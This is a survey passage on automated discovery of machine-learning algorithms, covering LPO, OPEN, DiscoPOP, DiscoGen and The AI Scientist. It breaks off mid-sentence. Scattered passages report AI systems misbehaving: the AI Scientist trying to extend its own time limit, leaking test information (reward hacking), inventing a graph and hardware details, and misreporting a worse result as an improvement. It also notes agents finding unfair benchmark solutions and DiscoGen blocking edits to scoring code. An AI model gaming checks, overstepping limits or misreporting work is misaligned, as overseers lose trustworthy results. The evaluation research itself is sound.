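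On unseen gridworlds, time-aware LPG finished with more reward than ordinary LPG at every training length. In one task it reached the top score in an eighth of the steps. Giving ordinary LPG a conventional schedule for changing its step size made no significant difference. When Jackson and colleagues trained the time-aware version with meta-gradients instead, it scored lower at every length and showed no sign of adapting to training length. They think this is because meta-gradients cover only a short stretch of training.

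Jackson and colleagues evolved time-aware LPO on one MinAtar game, Space Invaders. In three runs per task, it significantly outperformed PPO and LPO on a wide range of games and simulated robots, though it often overtook PPO only towards the end of training. Early in training, it resembles LPO in that it doesn't cap increases in the probability of good actions and makes bad actions more likely again after their probability has fallen a lot. By the end, the pattern has reversed, and it holds back good actions. In their ethics statement, they warn that automating the design of learning algorithms reduces people's knowledge of the learning process, so the process needs additional monitoring.

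### OPEN: a learned optimiser

During training, an optimiser sets how far each weight moves once its direction has been calculated. The usual choice is Adam, which was not designed for reinforcement learning. In *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024) evolved a replacement called OPEN, aimed at three problems: an agent's training data keep shifting as it learns, parts of its network can become inactive and stop learning, and it may settle on a poor strategy before it has explored enough.

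OPEN is a small network with memory that runs separately for every weight in the agent. Its 19 inputs include the current gradient, averages of past gradients, progress through training, the weight's depth in the network and how active the connected unit is. OPEN can also add random noise to the policy's weights to encourage exploration. The search optimized only the agent's final performance.

Goldie and colleagues first evolved a separate optimiser for each of five tasks. OPEN clearly beat all the alternatives on three MinAtar games and roughly equalled the best of them on the fourth game and on Ant. They then evolved one optimiser for all four games. Its average score was higher than Adam's, in large part because it scored about twice as much on Asterix. It was slightly worse than Adam on two other games. The search had optimised this same average, so a large gain on one game could outweigh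 small losses on others.

A version evolved on gridworlds beat Adam in all unseen gridworlds and with larger and smaller agents. On the JAX version of Crafter, it did much better than Adam with settings tuned on the same gridworlds, and only marginally worse than Adam tuned on the game itself.

Each single-task optimiser took 16 to 32 GPU-days, and all the experiments in the paper took about 2.1 GPU-years. Training an agent with OPEN took 30% to 64% longer than with Adam. Because the searches needed so much compute, Goldie and colleagues ran each main search only once, so the results don't show how much they depended on chance. They also found OPEN's behaviour difficult to explain, and nobody extracted a short formula from it as Lu and colleagues had from LPO.

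### The 2025 comparison

By 2025, language models offered another way to search for learning algorithms. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with the older methods. Black-box search trains a neural network by evolution strategies or, for LPG, by meta-gradients. Distillation then trains a second network, of the same size or smaller, to imitate the first. Symbolic distillation looks for a formula that imitates the first network. The language-model method followed a procedure from DiscoPOP, a system that Lu and others built in 2024. OpenAI's o3-mini received a hand-designed algorithm and its score, wrote a new algorithm as code, received the result and tried again.

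For most of the algorithms, the researchers ran one search on Ant and another on four MinAtar games, then tested the results on ten environments. The outcome depended on the algorithm:

- **PPO's penalty.** The language model's versions were significantly worse than the evolved network on the training tasks, but they were the best on new ones. They had stayed close to PPO, which already works on many tasks.
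- **A simple optimiser with eight inputs.** The language model won easily on both training and new tasks. On Ant, the evolved optimiser failed to learn.
- **OPEN without its memory.** The language model failed badly. It couldn't make good use of the extra inputs, and many of its proposals produced errors.
- **OPEN with memory.** The language model's version did better than the evolved one on new tasks, but it was very similar to Adam.
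- **LPG.** The researchers couldn't use the language model because there was no suitable hand-designed algorithm to start from.

The optimiser comparison somewhat favours the language model, because its proposals used a learning rate tuned separately for each test environment, information the evolved optimisers didn't have. Some of its improvements were also small. In one published exchange, PPO scored 0.970, the model's first proposal crashed, and the corrected version, which was eventually selected for Ant, scored 0.975. The next two proposals scored 0.941 and 0.630.

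Goldie and colleagues rated the methods as follows:

| Method | Extra agent training | Search time | Speed in use | Readability | Handling of complex algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box search | High | Slow | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Distillation, same size | None | Slow | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Distillation, smaller network | None | Medium | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | None | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium | Bad |
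| Language-model proposals | Low | Fast | Fast | Good | Medium |

The distillation methods need no extra agent training only because black-box search has already done it. Searching with language models takes little compute because they test tens of candidates instead of thousands.

Readable code makes odd behaviour easier to spot. The language model's penalty for MinAtar is a few lines long, and a reader can see that it never penalises changes to actions with a negative advantage. The formula that symbolic distillation found for OPEN on Ant is also readable, but it is useless because it amounts to a fixed step plus random noise and ignores the direction of the gradient.

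Goldie and colleagues recommend language models when an algorithm has few or easily understood inputs, a good starting point exists, and the algorithm's settings can be tuned for each new task. For algorithms with many inputs, they recommend black-box search, followed by distillation into a network of the same size if the algorithm has little or no memory. They ran each search once and expected their advice to change as language models improved. Models much stronger than o3-mini have appeared since, so its failure with OPEN's inputs may no longer be typical.

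## 2024: language models that write training objectives

Evolutionary search took thousands of training runs and often produced networks that nobody could interpret. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (June 2024), Lu, Chan and colleagues instead had a language model write candidate algorithms as code. They wanted a better loss function for preference optimisation, a standard stage in training chatbots that makes them more useful and less harmful. A better loss could therefore count as capability or safety work. Chris Lu, who belonged to both FLAIR and Sakana AI, led the study with two Cambridge researchers, and Foerster was one of three equal advisers.

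### From preference data to a margin

Preference optimisation trains a language model on a prompt and two answers, one that a rater preferred and one they rejected. In an example from Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the prompt is "The sky is", the preferred answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green".

The older way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A separate network, the reward model, first learns to give preferred answers higher scores. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning.

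DPO relies on the fact that the penalised problem has a known solution. Let r(y) be the reward for answer y, and let β set the strength of the penalty. The best possible model multiplies the starting version's probability for each answer by exp(r(y)/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + c

where π is the trained model, π_ref is its starting version and c depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other removes c. This leaves the margin, βρ, where

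ρ = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The margin measures how much training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

Suppose the starting version gives "blue" a probability of 40% and "green" 10%, and training changes these to 60% and 5%. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so ρ = log 1.5 − log 0.5 = 1.10. With β = 0.05, the margin is 0.055. Longer answers can have much larger margins because the log-probabilities of their tokens add up. When training begins, the model being trained is identical to the starting version, so every pair has a margin of 0.

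DPO assumes that a rater prefers y_w with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βρ)). Taking minus the logarithm of this probability gives the logistic loss:

log(1 + exp(−βρ))

DPO's logistic loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. According to Hugging Face, DPO usually widens the margin by making rejected answers less likely rather than by making preferred ones more likely.

The exponential loss, exp(−βρ), also falls as the margin grows, but it penalizes mistakes much more heavily than the logistic loss. At a margin of −3, the logistic loss is about 3 and the exponential loss is about 20. Another method, SLiC, uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βρ). Sakana AI noted when it announced the study that such methods often differ by only a few lines of code, which makes them convenient to search automatically.

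### How the search works

The language model that wrote the losses was OpenAI's GPT-4. The search repeats these steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the code and scores of four hand-designed losses, along with instructions to act as a machine learning researcher.
2. It replies with its reasoning, a name for a new loss and the code.
3. A program tests the code, for example by checking that its output has the right shape. If the test fails, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again.
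4. If the code works, the program trains a smaller language model with the new loss and scores the result.
5. The score goes back into the prompt, and GPT-4 proposes another loss.

The smaller model was a version of Google's Gemma with 7 billion weights, already trained on example conversations. Each training run took about 30 minutes on eight GPUs. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, provided the score. GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10, so it both wrote the losses and marked the results. Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses, using roughly 400 GPU-hours of training. The lab's evolutionary searches had needed far more runs, but with much smaller networks.

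In the published log of one search, GPT-4 began by adding a fixed offset to the logistic loss, which lowered the score from DPO's 7.89 to 7.71. It then tried an offset that varied with the model's confidence, which scored 7.52. The sum of the logistic and hinge losses scored 7.74, and giving the logistic part four times the weight of the hinge part raised this to 7.86.

Sakana AI described GPT-4's written reasoning as evidence of intelligent thought. The proposals do build on one another, but some of the reasoning contradicts the scores. GPT-4 wrongly claimed that its first loss had beaten the hinge loss, which had scored 7.88, and that the simple sum had slightly beaten DPO.

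A smaller experiment with image classifiers gives better evidence that GPT-4 used the feedback. When Lu and colleagues withheld the scores, its proposals were worse and it made fewer improvements during the search. With the scores, it found losses that beat the standard one and still worked with other network designs and longer training.

### Results on other tasks

The researchers then tested seven of the best losses on tasks that the search hadn't used. One of these tasks was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares two answers to the same instruction. The table shows how often each trained model beat GPT-4, with and without a correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

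| Loss | MT-Bench score | Wins against GPT-4 | Wins, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2% | 12.8% |
| DPO, Hugging Face's published model | 7.810 | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.1% | 13.6% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.3% | 12.3% |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | 7.916 | 13.2% | 14.8% |
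| PFL | 7.900 | 8.2% | 10.7% |

All seven beat DPO on MT-Bench, but their MT-Bench scores predicted performance on AlpacaEval poorly. DBAQL scored highest on MT-Bench but did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. Lu and colleagues chose LRML as their main result, although it ranked sixth of the seven on MT-Bench, and named it Discovered Preference Optimization, or DiscoPOP. They chose it partly for its consistent results on the new tasks, so those tasks aren't a fully independent test of it.

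The gains are also small compared with the difference between the two DPO models. Without the length correction, DiscoPOP beat the researchers' DPO model by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point on each figure. With the correction, it did no better than Hugging Face's DPO model. Against the model before preference training, DiscoPOP had the best length-corrected win rate, at 65.2% compared with 63.3% for the researchers' DPO model.

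PADLL did about as well on AlpacaEval and is much simpler. It multiplies the logistic loss by 0.9 when the margin is zero or positive and by 0.45 when it is negative, so pairs the model gets wrong count half as much.

On summaries of Reddit posts, DiscoPOP did slightly worse than DPO on three of four measures. It beat human-preferred summaries 87.6% of the time, compared with 88.3% for DPO. In a third task, the small model GPT-2 learned to complete film reviews in a positive tone. With β between 0.025 and 0.1, DiscoPOP produced more positive reviews than DPO and stayed closer to the starting model.

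These results indicate that the search found several losses competitive with DPO on different tasks, and that some may be better for dialogue. They provide weaker support for the paper's description of DiscoPOP as "state-of-the-art", especially for summaries.

### The DiscoPOP formula

DiscoPOP mixes the logistic and exponential losses in proportions that depend on the margin:

loss = (1 − s) log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + s exp(−βρ), where s = σ(βρ/τ) and τ = 0.05

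The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), rises from 0 to 1, so s is the weight on the exponential loss. At βρ = −0.1, s is σ(−2) = 0.119, and the loss is 0.881 × 0.744 + 0.119 × 1.105 = 0.787. The table gives other values.

| Margin βρ | Weight s | Logistic loss | Exponential loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.65 | 0.97 |
| −0.1 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.79 |
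| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Both component losses fall steadily as the margin increases, but their weighted mixture rises between margins of about −0.12 and 0.07. It is 0.79 at a margin of −0.1 and 0.87 at 0.1. The mixture rises because the exponential loss is always the larger of the two, and near zero the weight shifts to it faster than either loss falls. Every pair starts training at a margin of 0, where reducing the loss means lowering the margin and so favouring the rejected answer.

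Lu and colleagues called this surprising and suggested that it might help by creating a kind of curriculum or adding randomness. They also suggested that the dip in the loss could trap pairs with unreliable labels. In the film-review task, 1.35% of the training pairs fell in the rising section. A separate model's positivity scores for the two reviews differed by an average of 0.98 in these pairs, compared with 3.90 in the rest. That fits the idea, but pairs of similar reviews would probably end up with small margins under other losses too. (The paper also gives the ends of the section as βρ = −2.37 and 1.44, which match the formula only as values of ρ, so it is unclear which pairs the researchers counted.)

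The unusual shape of DiscoPOP's loss also means that some theoretical results don't cover it. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses a broad family of losses, but it requires all of them except the hinge loss to be decreasing at a margin of zero, and DiscoPOP's loss is not.

DiscoPOP was unreliable at values of β far from the 0.05 used throughout the search. At 0.01, the film-review model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, possibly because training had settled in the dip. At 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and training collapsed.

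GPT-4's original code computed s from ρ alone, so changing β would have changed the shape of the loss. The researchers replaced ρ with βρ/τ, which equals ρ when β is 0.05. In 2026, Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* described DiscoPOP as "discovered and written entirely by an LLM", which leaves out this correction and the researchers' choice among the candidates.

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searched for a loss on simulated robots and then transferred the result to language models, whereas DiscoPOP's search trained language models from the start. People have also kept designing losses by hand. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports better results than DPO and two of its variants, but doesn't compare them with DiscoPOP's. Hugging Face's library offers DiscoPOP as one of more than a dozen losses, with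 the logistic loss as the default.

### DiscoGen: a generator of research tasks

Goldie and colleagues reused the DiscoPOP procedure in their 2025 comparison of search methods. Later that year the lab released DiscoBench, a set of tasks for testing how well language-model agents discover algorithms. It tests each algorithm on datasets the agent hasn't seen. Its designers objected that existing benchmarks usually test an algorithm on the same problems the agent used to develop it.

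The project grew into DiscoGen, which generates such tasks automatically. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in 14 areas, including image classification, language modelling and unlearning (removing unwanted knowledge or behaviour from a trained model). A short configuration file specifies which parts of a program the agent can rewrite, which datasets it can use and which are for the final test.

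In one example, the agent has to write a loss function and a network design for reinforcement learning. It can experiment on a walking robot and an Atari-style game, and the final test uses a different robot task and Craftax. DiscoGen creates the test code only after the agent has finished and overwrites every file the agent wasn't allowed to change. This prevents the agent from raising its score by editing the scoring code.

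For most areas, the number of possible tasks is

N = 6b(2^m − 1)(3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The factor of 6 comes from three possible goals (performance, speed or energy use) multiplied by two starting points (working code or an empty template). The number of variants of the underlying program is b. An agent can work on any non-empty selection of the m parts, which gives 2^m − 1 choices. Each of the d datasets can be used for development, used for testing or left out, with at least one for development and one for testing. Greenhouse gas prediction has b = 1, m = 2 and d = 4, so it has 6 × 1 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks.

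The total of about 99 billion tasks overstates their variety, because about 98% belong to one area, multi-agent reinforcement learning, which has 17 datasets to combine. The median area has about 60,000 tasks. Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing an area before sampling a task, so that multi-agent reinforcement learning doesn't dominate the sample.

### How well the agents did

By 2026, DiscoBench had become a fixed selection of DiscoGen tasks. Goldie and colleagues used it to test three openly available language models, each working as an agent that could read files and run code. The agents started from empty templates and had three attempts at each task. The table shows each agent's Elo rating on the unseen datasets and how often it produced a working algorithm. Elo is a rating system from chess in which a higher number means more wins in direct comparisons.

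| Agent's model | Success, one part to write | Success, all parts to write | Elo on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 998 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 931 |
| Devstral2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 928 |
| Standard human-written code | – | – | 1144 |

On the usual Elo scale, the gap between DeepSeek-v3.2 and the standard code means that the agent's algorithm would win about 30% of the time. Failed attempts don't explain the gap, because the comparison didn't penalise them. Many of the standard algorithms are well known, so the agents could have reproduced them. Attempts often failed because of syntax errors or because the code worked only on the development datasets, for example by assuming inputs of a fixed size.

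DeepSeek-v3.2 trailed the standard code by 98 points on the development datasets and by 146 on the unseen ones. This suggests that some of its algorithms overfit the development datasets, a problem that would not show up in a benchmark without separate test datasets.

Tasks became harder as the agents had to write more components. The *DiscoGen* website, by Goldie, Wang and colleagues, gives results from an earlier round of tests with four reinforcement learning components. DeepSeek-v3.2 succeeded in 75% of attempts when it had to write one component, 47% with two, 8% with three and none with all four. In a separate test on quick-to-run tasks, starting from working code raised DeepSeek-v3.2's success rate from 75% to 92%, but its algorithms often stayed close to the originals.

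Goldie and colleagues also used DiscoGen to improve an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the instructions for DeepSeek-v3.2 over 30 rounds, using the agent's results as feedback. When every round used the same task, the agent later reached an Elo rating of 965 on new tasks from the areas used for tuning. With a different task in each round, it reached 1067. In areas left out of the tuning, the ratings were 983 and 1024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for wider transfer is weaker. The researchers suggest that environment design could be used to choose tasks of suitable difficulty for such agents, as the lab used it to choose mazes for earlier agents.

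The three models in these tests were much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026, and newer agents have done better on other benchmarks. The research agent in *AIRA_2* (2026) beat the best published result on a code-generation task in all three of its runs, although the perfect scores on some other tasks usually came from unfair solutions, according to the paper. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) examined whether agents were merely adjusting settings. On its scientific benchmarks, agents that could change only the settings achieved a small fraction of the gains they made when they could also change the loss function and network design.

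## August 2024: how the AI Scientist wrote and scored papers

In the DiscoPOP study, GPT-4 wrote loss functions, but people chose the research question and wrote the paper. Two months later, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave those jobs to language models as well in *The AI Scientist*. In their pipeline, a model proposes an idea, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it, for about $15 or less. They reported that some of the papers were good enough for a top machine learning conference, based on scores from the pipeline's own Automated Reviewer rather than from outside reviewers.

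### The starting code

This first system is template-based, meaning that people supply a working experiment for it to modify. Each template contains a short program that trains a small model and records the results, another program that draws graphs, and the section headings of a conference paper. People also write one or two sample ideas, such as changing the learning rate.

Lu and colleagues prepared three templates. The first trains diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators, on simple two-dimensional shapes. The second trains a small language model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works and two other collections of text. The third trains a network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. It is for studying grokking, a poorly understood effect in which a network's accuracy on new examples suddenly jumps long after it has learned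 its training examples.

Lu and colleagues kept the experiments very small to reduce computation, which limits what the papers can show. In the diffusion template, training one model takes about 37 seconds.

### From an idea to a finished paper

A harness, the outer program that prompts the language model and runs its code, takes each idea through these steps:

1. **Idea.** The model sees the template's code and the archive of earlier ideas. It writes a new idea with an experimental plan, and scores it from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It has three rounds to revise the idea.
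2. **Literature check.** The model can make up to ten searches of Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific papers, and reads the abstracts of the top ten results each time. It then decides whether the idea is new.
3. **Experiments.** The model plans up to five experiments and edits the code through Aider, an open-source coding assistant. If the code crashes or exceeds the two-hour limit, the harness returns the error and the model tries again, up to four times. (In some cases it tried to extend the limit instead.)
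4. **Notes.** After each experiment, the model records the results in a journal and revises its plan. At the end, it makes the graphs and describes each one in its notes.
5. **Paper.** The model fills in the paper section by section from the notes. It searches for references in up to 20 rounds, cuts repetition and corrects errors that stop the document from compiling.
6. **Review.** The Automated Reviewer scores the finished paper.

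The system can also add review scores to the archive so that new ideas can build on earlier results. Lu and colleagues skipped this step in the reported runs and generated all the ideas first, which let them run the experiments in parallel. They saw no drop in the average review score. The archive therefore held untested proposals, whereas MAP-Elites selects robot designs for its archive by how well they walk.

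The model's own scores weren't much of a substitute. The supplement to Lu and colleagues' 2026 *Nature* article lists ideas from a grokking run by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude gave an interestingness score of 8 or 9 to each of the first 22 ideas it added.

The archive also did not prevent repetition. Claude's 15th idea was to track mutual information (a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another) during grokking. Its 46th idea was much the same study under the same name, and Claude marked both as new. It also proposed studying "lottery tickets", small parts of a network that can learn the task alone, as both its 20th and 47th ideas, but the literature check caught those two.

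### An example: "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising"

Lu and colleagues examined one paper in detail. It came from the sixth idea in a run where Claude Sonnet 3.5 worked on diffusion models. Claude had scored the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty.

A diffusion model generates data by removing noise. In training, the program adds a random amount of noise to a real example, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate a new example, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in small steps. This template uses 100 steps, and its examples are points on a plane that together form a circle, a dinosaur, a line or a pair of crescents called "moons".

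Claude proposed replacing the single network with two, one for the overall shape and one for fine detail. For a noisy point x at step t, the predicted noise is

w₁(t) G(x, t) + w₂(t) L(u, t), where u = Wx + b

G is the "global" network and L is the "local" one. A third, smaller network sets the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1 and can change from step to step. The upscaling layer, Wx + b, turns the point's two coordinates into four numbers, which were meant to help the local network capture detail.

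The upscaling doesn't work because the code passes only the first two of the four numbers to the local network. Both networks therefore receive two numbers, and the layer only changes the coordinates. The finished paper still describes a four-number input. Using all four would not have added information, since they are calculated from the same two coordinates.

The table shows the paper's results. The scores estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution of the generated points differs from that of the real ones, so lower scores are better.

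| Experiment | Circle | Dinosaur | Line | Moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original single network | 0.354 | 0.989 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
| Two networks, equal weights | 0.369 | 0.820 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| Two networks, learned weights | 0.347 | 0.871 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| Analysis of the learned weights | 0.361 | 1.034 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| Improved weight network | 0.345 | 0.862 | 0.153 | 0.093 |
| Change from first row to last | −2.5% | −12.8% | −5.0% | +3.3% |

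Lu and colleagues checked the main figures against the experiment logs and found that they matched, but Claude misinterpreted the result for the moons shape. It reported a rise in divergence as a "3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)", although lower is better, and wrongly concluded that the divergence had fallen on all four shapes.

The 12.8% gain on the dinosaur is also less convincing than it looks. Equal weights did better there (0.820) than any version with learned weights, although learned weights were the main idea. The fourth experiment seems to have trained the same model as the third to study its weights. If so, chance alone raised the dinosaur score from 0.871 to 1.034, a difference of 0.163, which is larger than the claimed improvement of 0.127.

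The extra network could also explain some of the gain. Each of the two networks is about as large as the original, and average training time rose from 37 to 75 seconds. Claude didn't compare the pair with one network of twice the original size. Lu and colleagues suspect the design works as a mixture of experts, in which several networks share a task and another decides how much each contributes. They suggest a human supervisor might redirect the project to investigate this.

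Claude invented some details. It wrote that the experiments ran on Nvidia V100 GPUs, but it had no way of knowing the hardware, and they ran on the newer H100s. It also guessed the software version. The paper has only nine references, two of them to the same work. Two sentences break off after "12.8", probably because Claude typed a bare percent sign, which the typesetting program treats as the start of a comment.

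Claude also did some things well, improving the weight network after weak early results and designing a new graph that shows how the weights change as noise is removed. Lu and colleagues compared its performance to that of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not fully understand why it works. They advised readers to treat the generated papers as hints worth following up rather than take their findings at face value.

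The Automated Reviewer gave the paper 5 out of 10 and rejected it. Its review reasonably criticized the simple datasets, the extra computing cost and the lack of a theoretical justification. It didn't mention that the moons result had got worse. Two of its five criticisms concern "aggregators", which the paper doesn't contain. Lu and colleagues credit the reviewer with asking how the upscaling affects the local network, but that question doesn't appear in the review they published.

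### Results from twelve runs

Lu and colleagues ran each template with four language models: Claude Sonnet 3.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For each template, each model added 50 ideas to the sample ideas. Of the 616 total ideas, 290 became complete papers.

The next table gives the 2024 scores alongside those from a newer version of the Automated Reviewer, which Lu and colleagues published in 2026. The 2024 cost per paper is the approximate total cost of a run divided by the number of papers from that run.

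| Template and model | Ideas | Papers | Cost per paper | Mean score, 2024 | Top score, 2024 | Mean score, 2026 | Top score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, Claude | 51 | 38 | $7 | 3.82 | 6 | 2.97 | 4 |
| Diffusion, GPT-4o | 51 | 16 | $19 | 3.70 | 5 | 2.81 | 3 |
| Diffusion, DeepSeek | 51 | 31 | $0.32 | 3.32 | 5 | 2.61 | 3 |
| Diffusion, Llama | 51 | 21 | $6 | 2.30 | 3 | 1.30 | 2 |
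| Language, Claude | 52 | 20 | $13 | 4.05 | 5 | 2.89 | 3 |
| Language, GPT-4o | 52 | 16 | $19 | 3.25 | 5 | 2.60 | 3 |
| Language, DeepSeek | 52 | 23 | $0.43 | 3.21 | 4 | 2.63 | 3 |
| Language, Llama | 52 | 21 | $6 | 2.31 | 3 | 1.16 | 2 |
| Grokking, Claude | 51 | 25 | $10 | 3.44 | 5 | 3.40 | 5 |
| Grokking, GPT-4o | 51 | 13 | $23 | 2.92 | 3 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Grokking, DeepSeek | 51 | 36 | $0.28 | 3.13 | 4 | 2.81 | 4 |
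| Grokking, Llama | 51 | 30 | $4 | 2.00 | 3 | 1.11 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues give a typical cost of $10 to $15 per paper. The average across all twelve runs is about $7, though GPT-4o's papers cost more than $15 each. Language models accounted for most of the cost. Each run also occupied eight H100 GPUs for about 12 hours, although the experiments were too small to use them fully.

GPT-4o's papers were expensive partly because it often wrote documents that would not compile. In the language template, 30 of its ideas got through the experiments but only 16 became papers. DeepSeek Coder was by far the cheapest, but it often failed to use Aider's tools correctly. Papers by DeepSeek Coder and Llama often lacked sections or results.

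A finished paper could also rest on a flawed experiment. Some ideas in the language template improved the model's predictions by leaking information about later characters, so the model could partly see what it was meant to predict. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its intended goal. In the paper "StyleFusion", which scored 5, the labels for writing style appeared to be random, and the gains may have come simply from making the network larger. Another paper, which linked grokking to data compression, included an invented graph.

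Other ideas were more promising. One paper compared ways of initializing a network's weights and found that two of them consistently led to faster grokking than the usual defaults. Lu and colleagues called this a basic study with an interesting result. In the 2026 supplement, they also describe a case in which a human team later published a very similar idea in a physics journal and carried it out better.

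The scores don't quite support the claim about passing a top conference's threshold. Papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, average about 6 from human reviewers. In 2024 only one run produced any paper with a 6, and no paper scored higher. The newer reviewer gave lower average scores in all twelve runs. It gave no paper more than 5, and its top score in the run that had earlier scored a 6 was 4. The later tables list slightly fewer papers, so the two sets may differ a little.

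### How the Automated Reviewer works

The 2024 reviewer used GPT-4o. It received the text of a paper without the figures, the instructions that NeurIPS gives its human reviewers, and one human-written review as an example. The prompt also included instructions to be critical and to reject a paper if unsure. The reviewer wrote five reviews, each with up to five rounds of revision. GPT-4o then took the role of area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference, and combined the five into one. The result contained scores, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision. Each review cost 25 to 50 cents.

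To test the reviewer, Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which makes its decisions on rejected papers public too. Two kinds of error are possible:

- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of papers rejected by the conference that the reviewer would accept.
- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of papers accepted by the conference that the reviewer would reject.

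Balanced accuracy gives the two groups of papers equal weight:

balanced accuracy = [(1 − FPR) + (1 − FNR)] / 2

Ordinary accuracy can mislead because most submissions are rejected. In the 2024 test, a reviewer that rejected every paper would have been right 59% of the time. But its false positive rate would have been 0 and its false negative rate 1, so its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5, the same as random guessing.

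The comparison figures for human reviewers come from an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021, in which two independent committees reviewed the same 10% of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process. In an earlier experiment in 2014, the committees disagreed on 25.9% of 166 papers, compared with the 37.5% expected if they had chosen at random (NeurIPS, 2021).

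The human "errors" are therefore disagreements between two committees, and either committee may have been right. A human false negative rate of 52% means that when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. The machine's errors are disagreements with ICLR's decisions, which presumably also depend a lot on chance, so even a perfect judge of quality would not match them all.

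The table brings together the human figures and the two validations of the Automated Reviewer.

| Reviewer | Papers | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | NeurIPS 2021 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, its own decisions | ICLR 2022 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, accepting from a score of 6 | ICLR 2022 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
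| o4-mini | ICLR 2025 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

### The 2024 validation

The first validation used 500 papers from ICLR 2022. GPT-4o's own accept-or-reject decisions turned down 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted. Lu and colleagues therefore counted any score of 6 or more as an acceptance instead. This raised balanced accuracy from 0.60 to 0.65, close to the 0.66 for human reviewers. Ordinary accuracy with this threshold was 0.66, compared with 0.73 for human reviewers.

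They also described the reviewer's F1 score as superhuman, at 0.57 against 0.49 for human reviewers. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are correct with the share of acceptable papers that it accepts. A high score doesn't necessarily indicate good judgement. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted every paper the conference had accepted and 95% of those it had rejected. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.52, but its F1 of 0.55 was also higher than the human score.

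The correlation between the machine's score and the average human score was 0.18, while the correlation between two individual human reviewers was 0.14. Both are low, and the comparison favours the machine because an average of several reviewers' scores is less erratic than one reviewer's score and so is easier to match.

The choice of papers may also have helped. GPT-4o could have seen the 2022 papers and their reviews in training, though Lu and colleagues found that language models were far from able to reproduce old reviews word for word. The accepted papers were final versions, which their authors could have improved after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions. This difference could make the two groups easier to tell apart.

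### The validation published in 2026

For the *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues rebuilt the reviewer with o4-mini, a later OpenAI model, and tested it on more papers. On 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, its balanced accuracy was 0.69. The model's training data might have included some of those decisions, so they also tested it on papers from 2025, after that data ended, and its balanced accuracy was 0.66. The drop could reflect memorized decisions or chance, since the margins of error are 0.04 and 0.03.

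On the 2025 papers, the machine and the human committees have the same balanced accuracy but opposite errors. The machine accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and turned down 17% of those it had accepted. For people, the figures are 17% and 52%. Either pair gives

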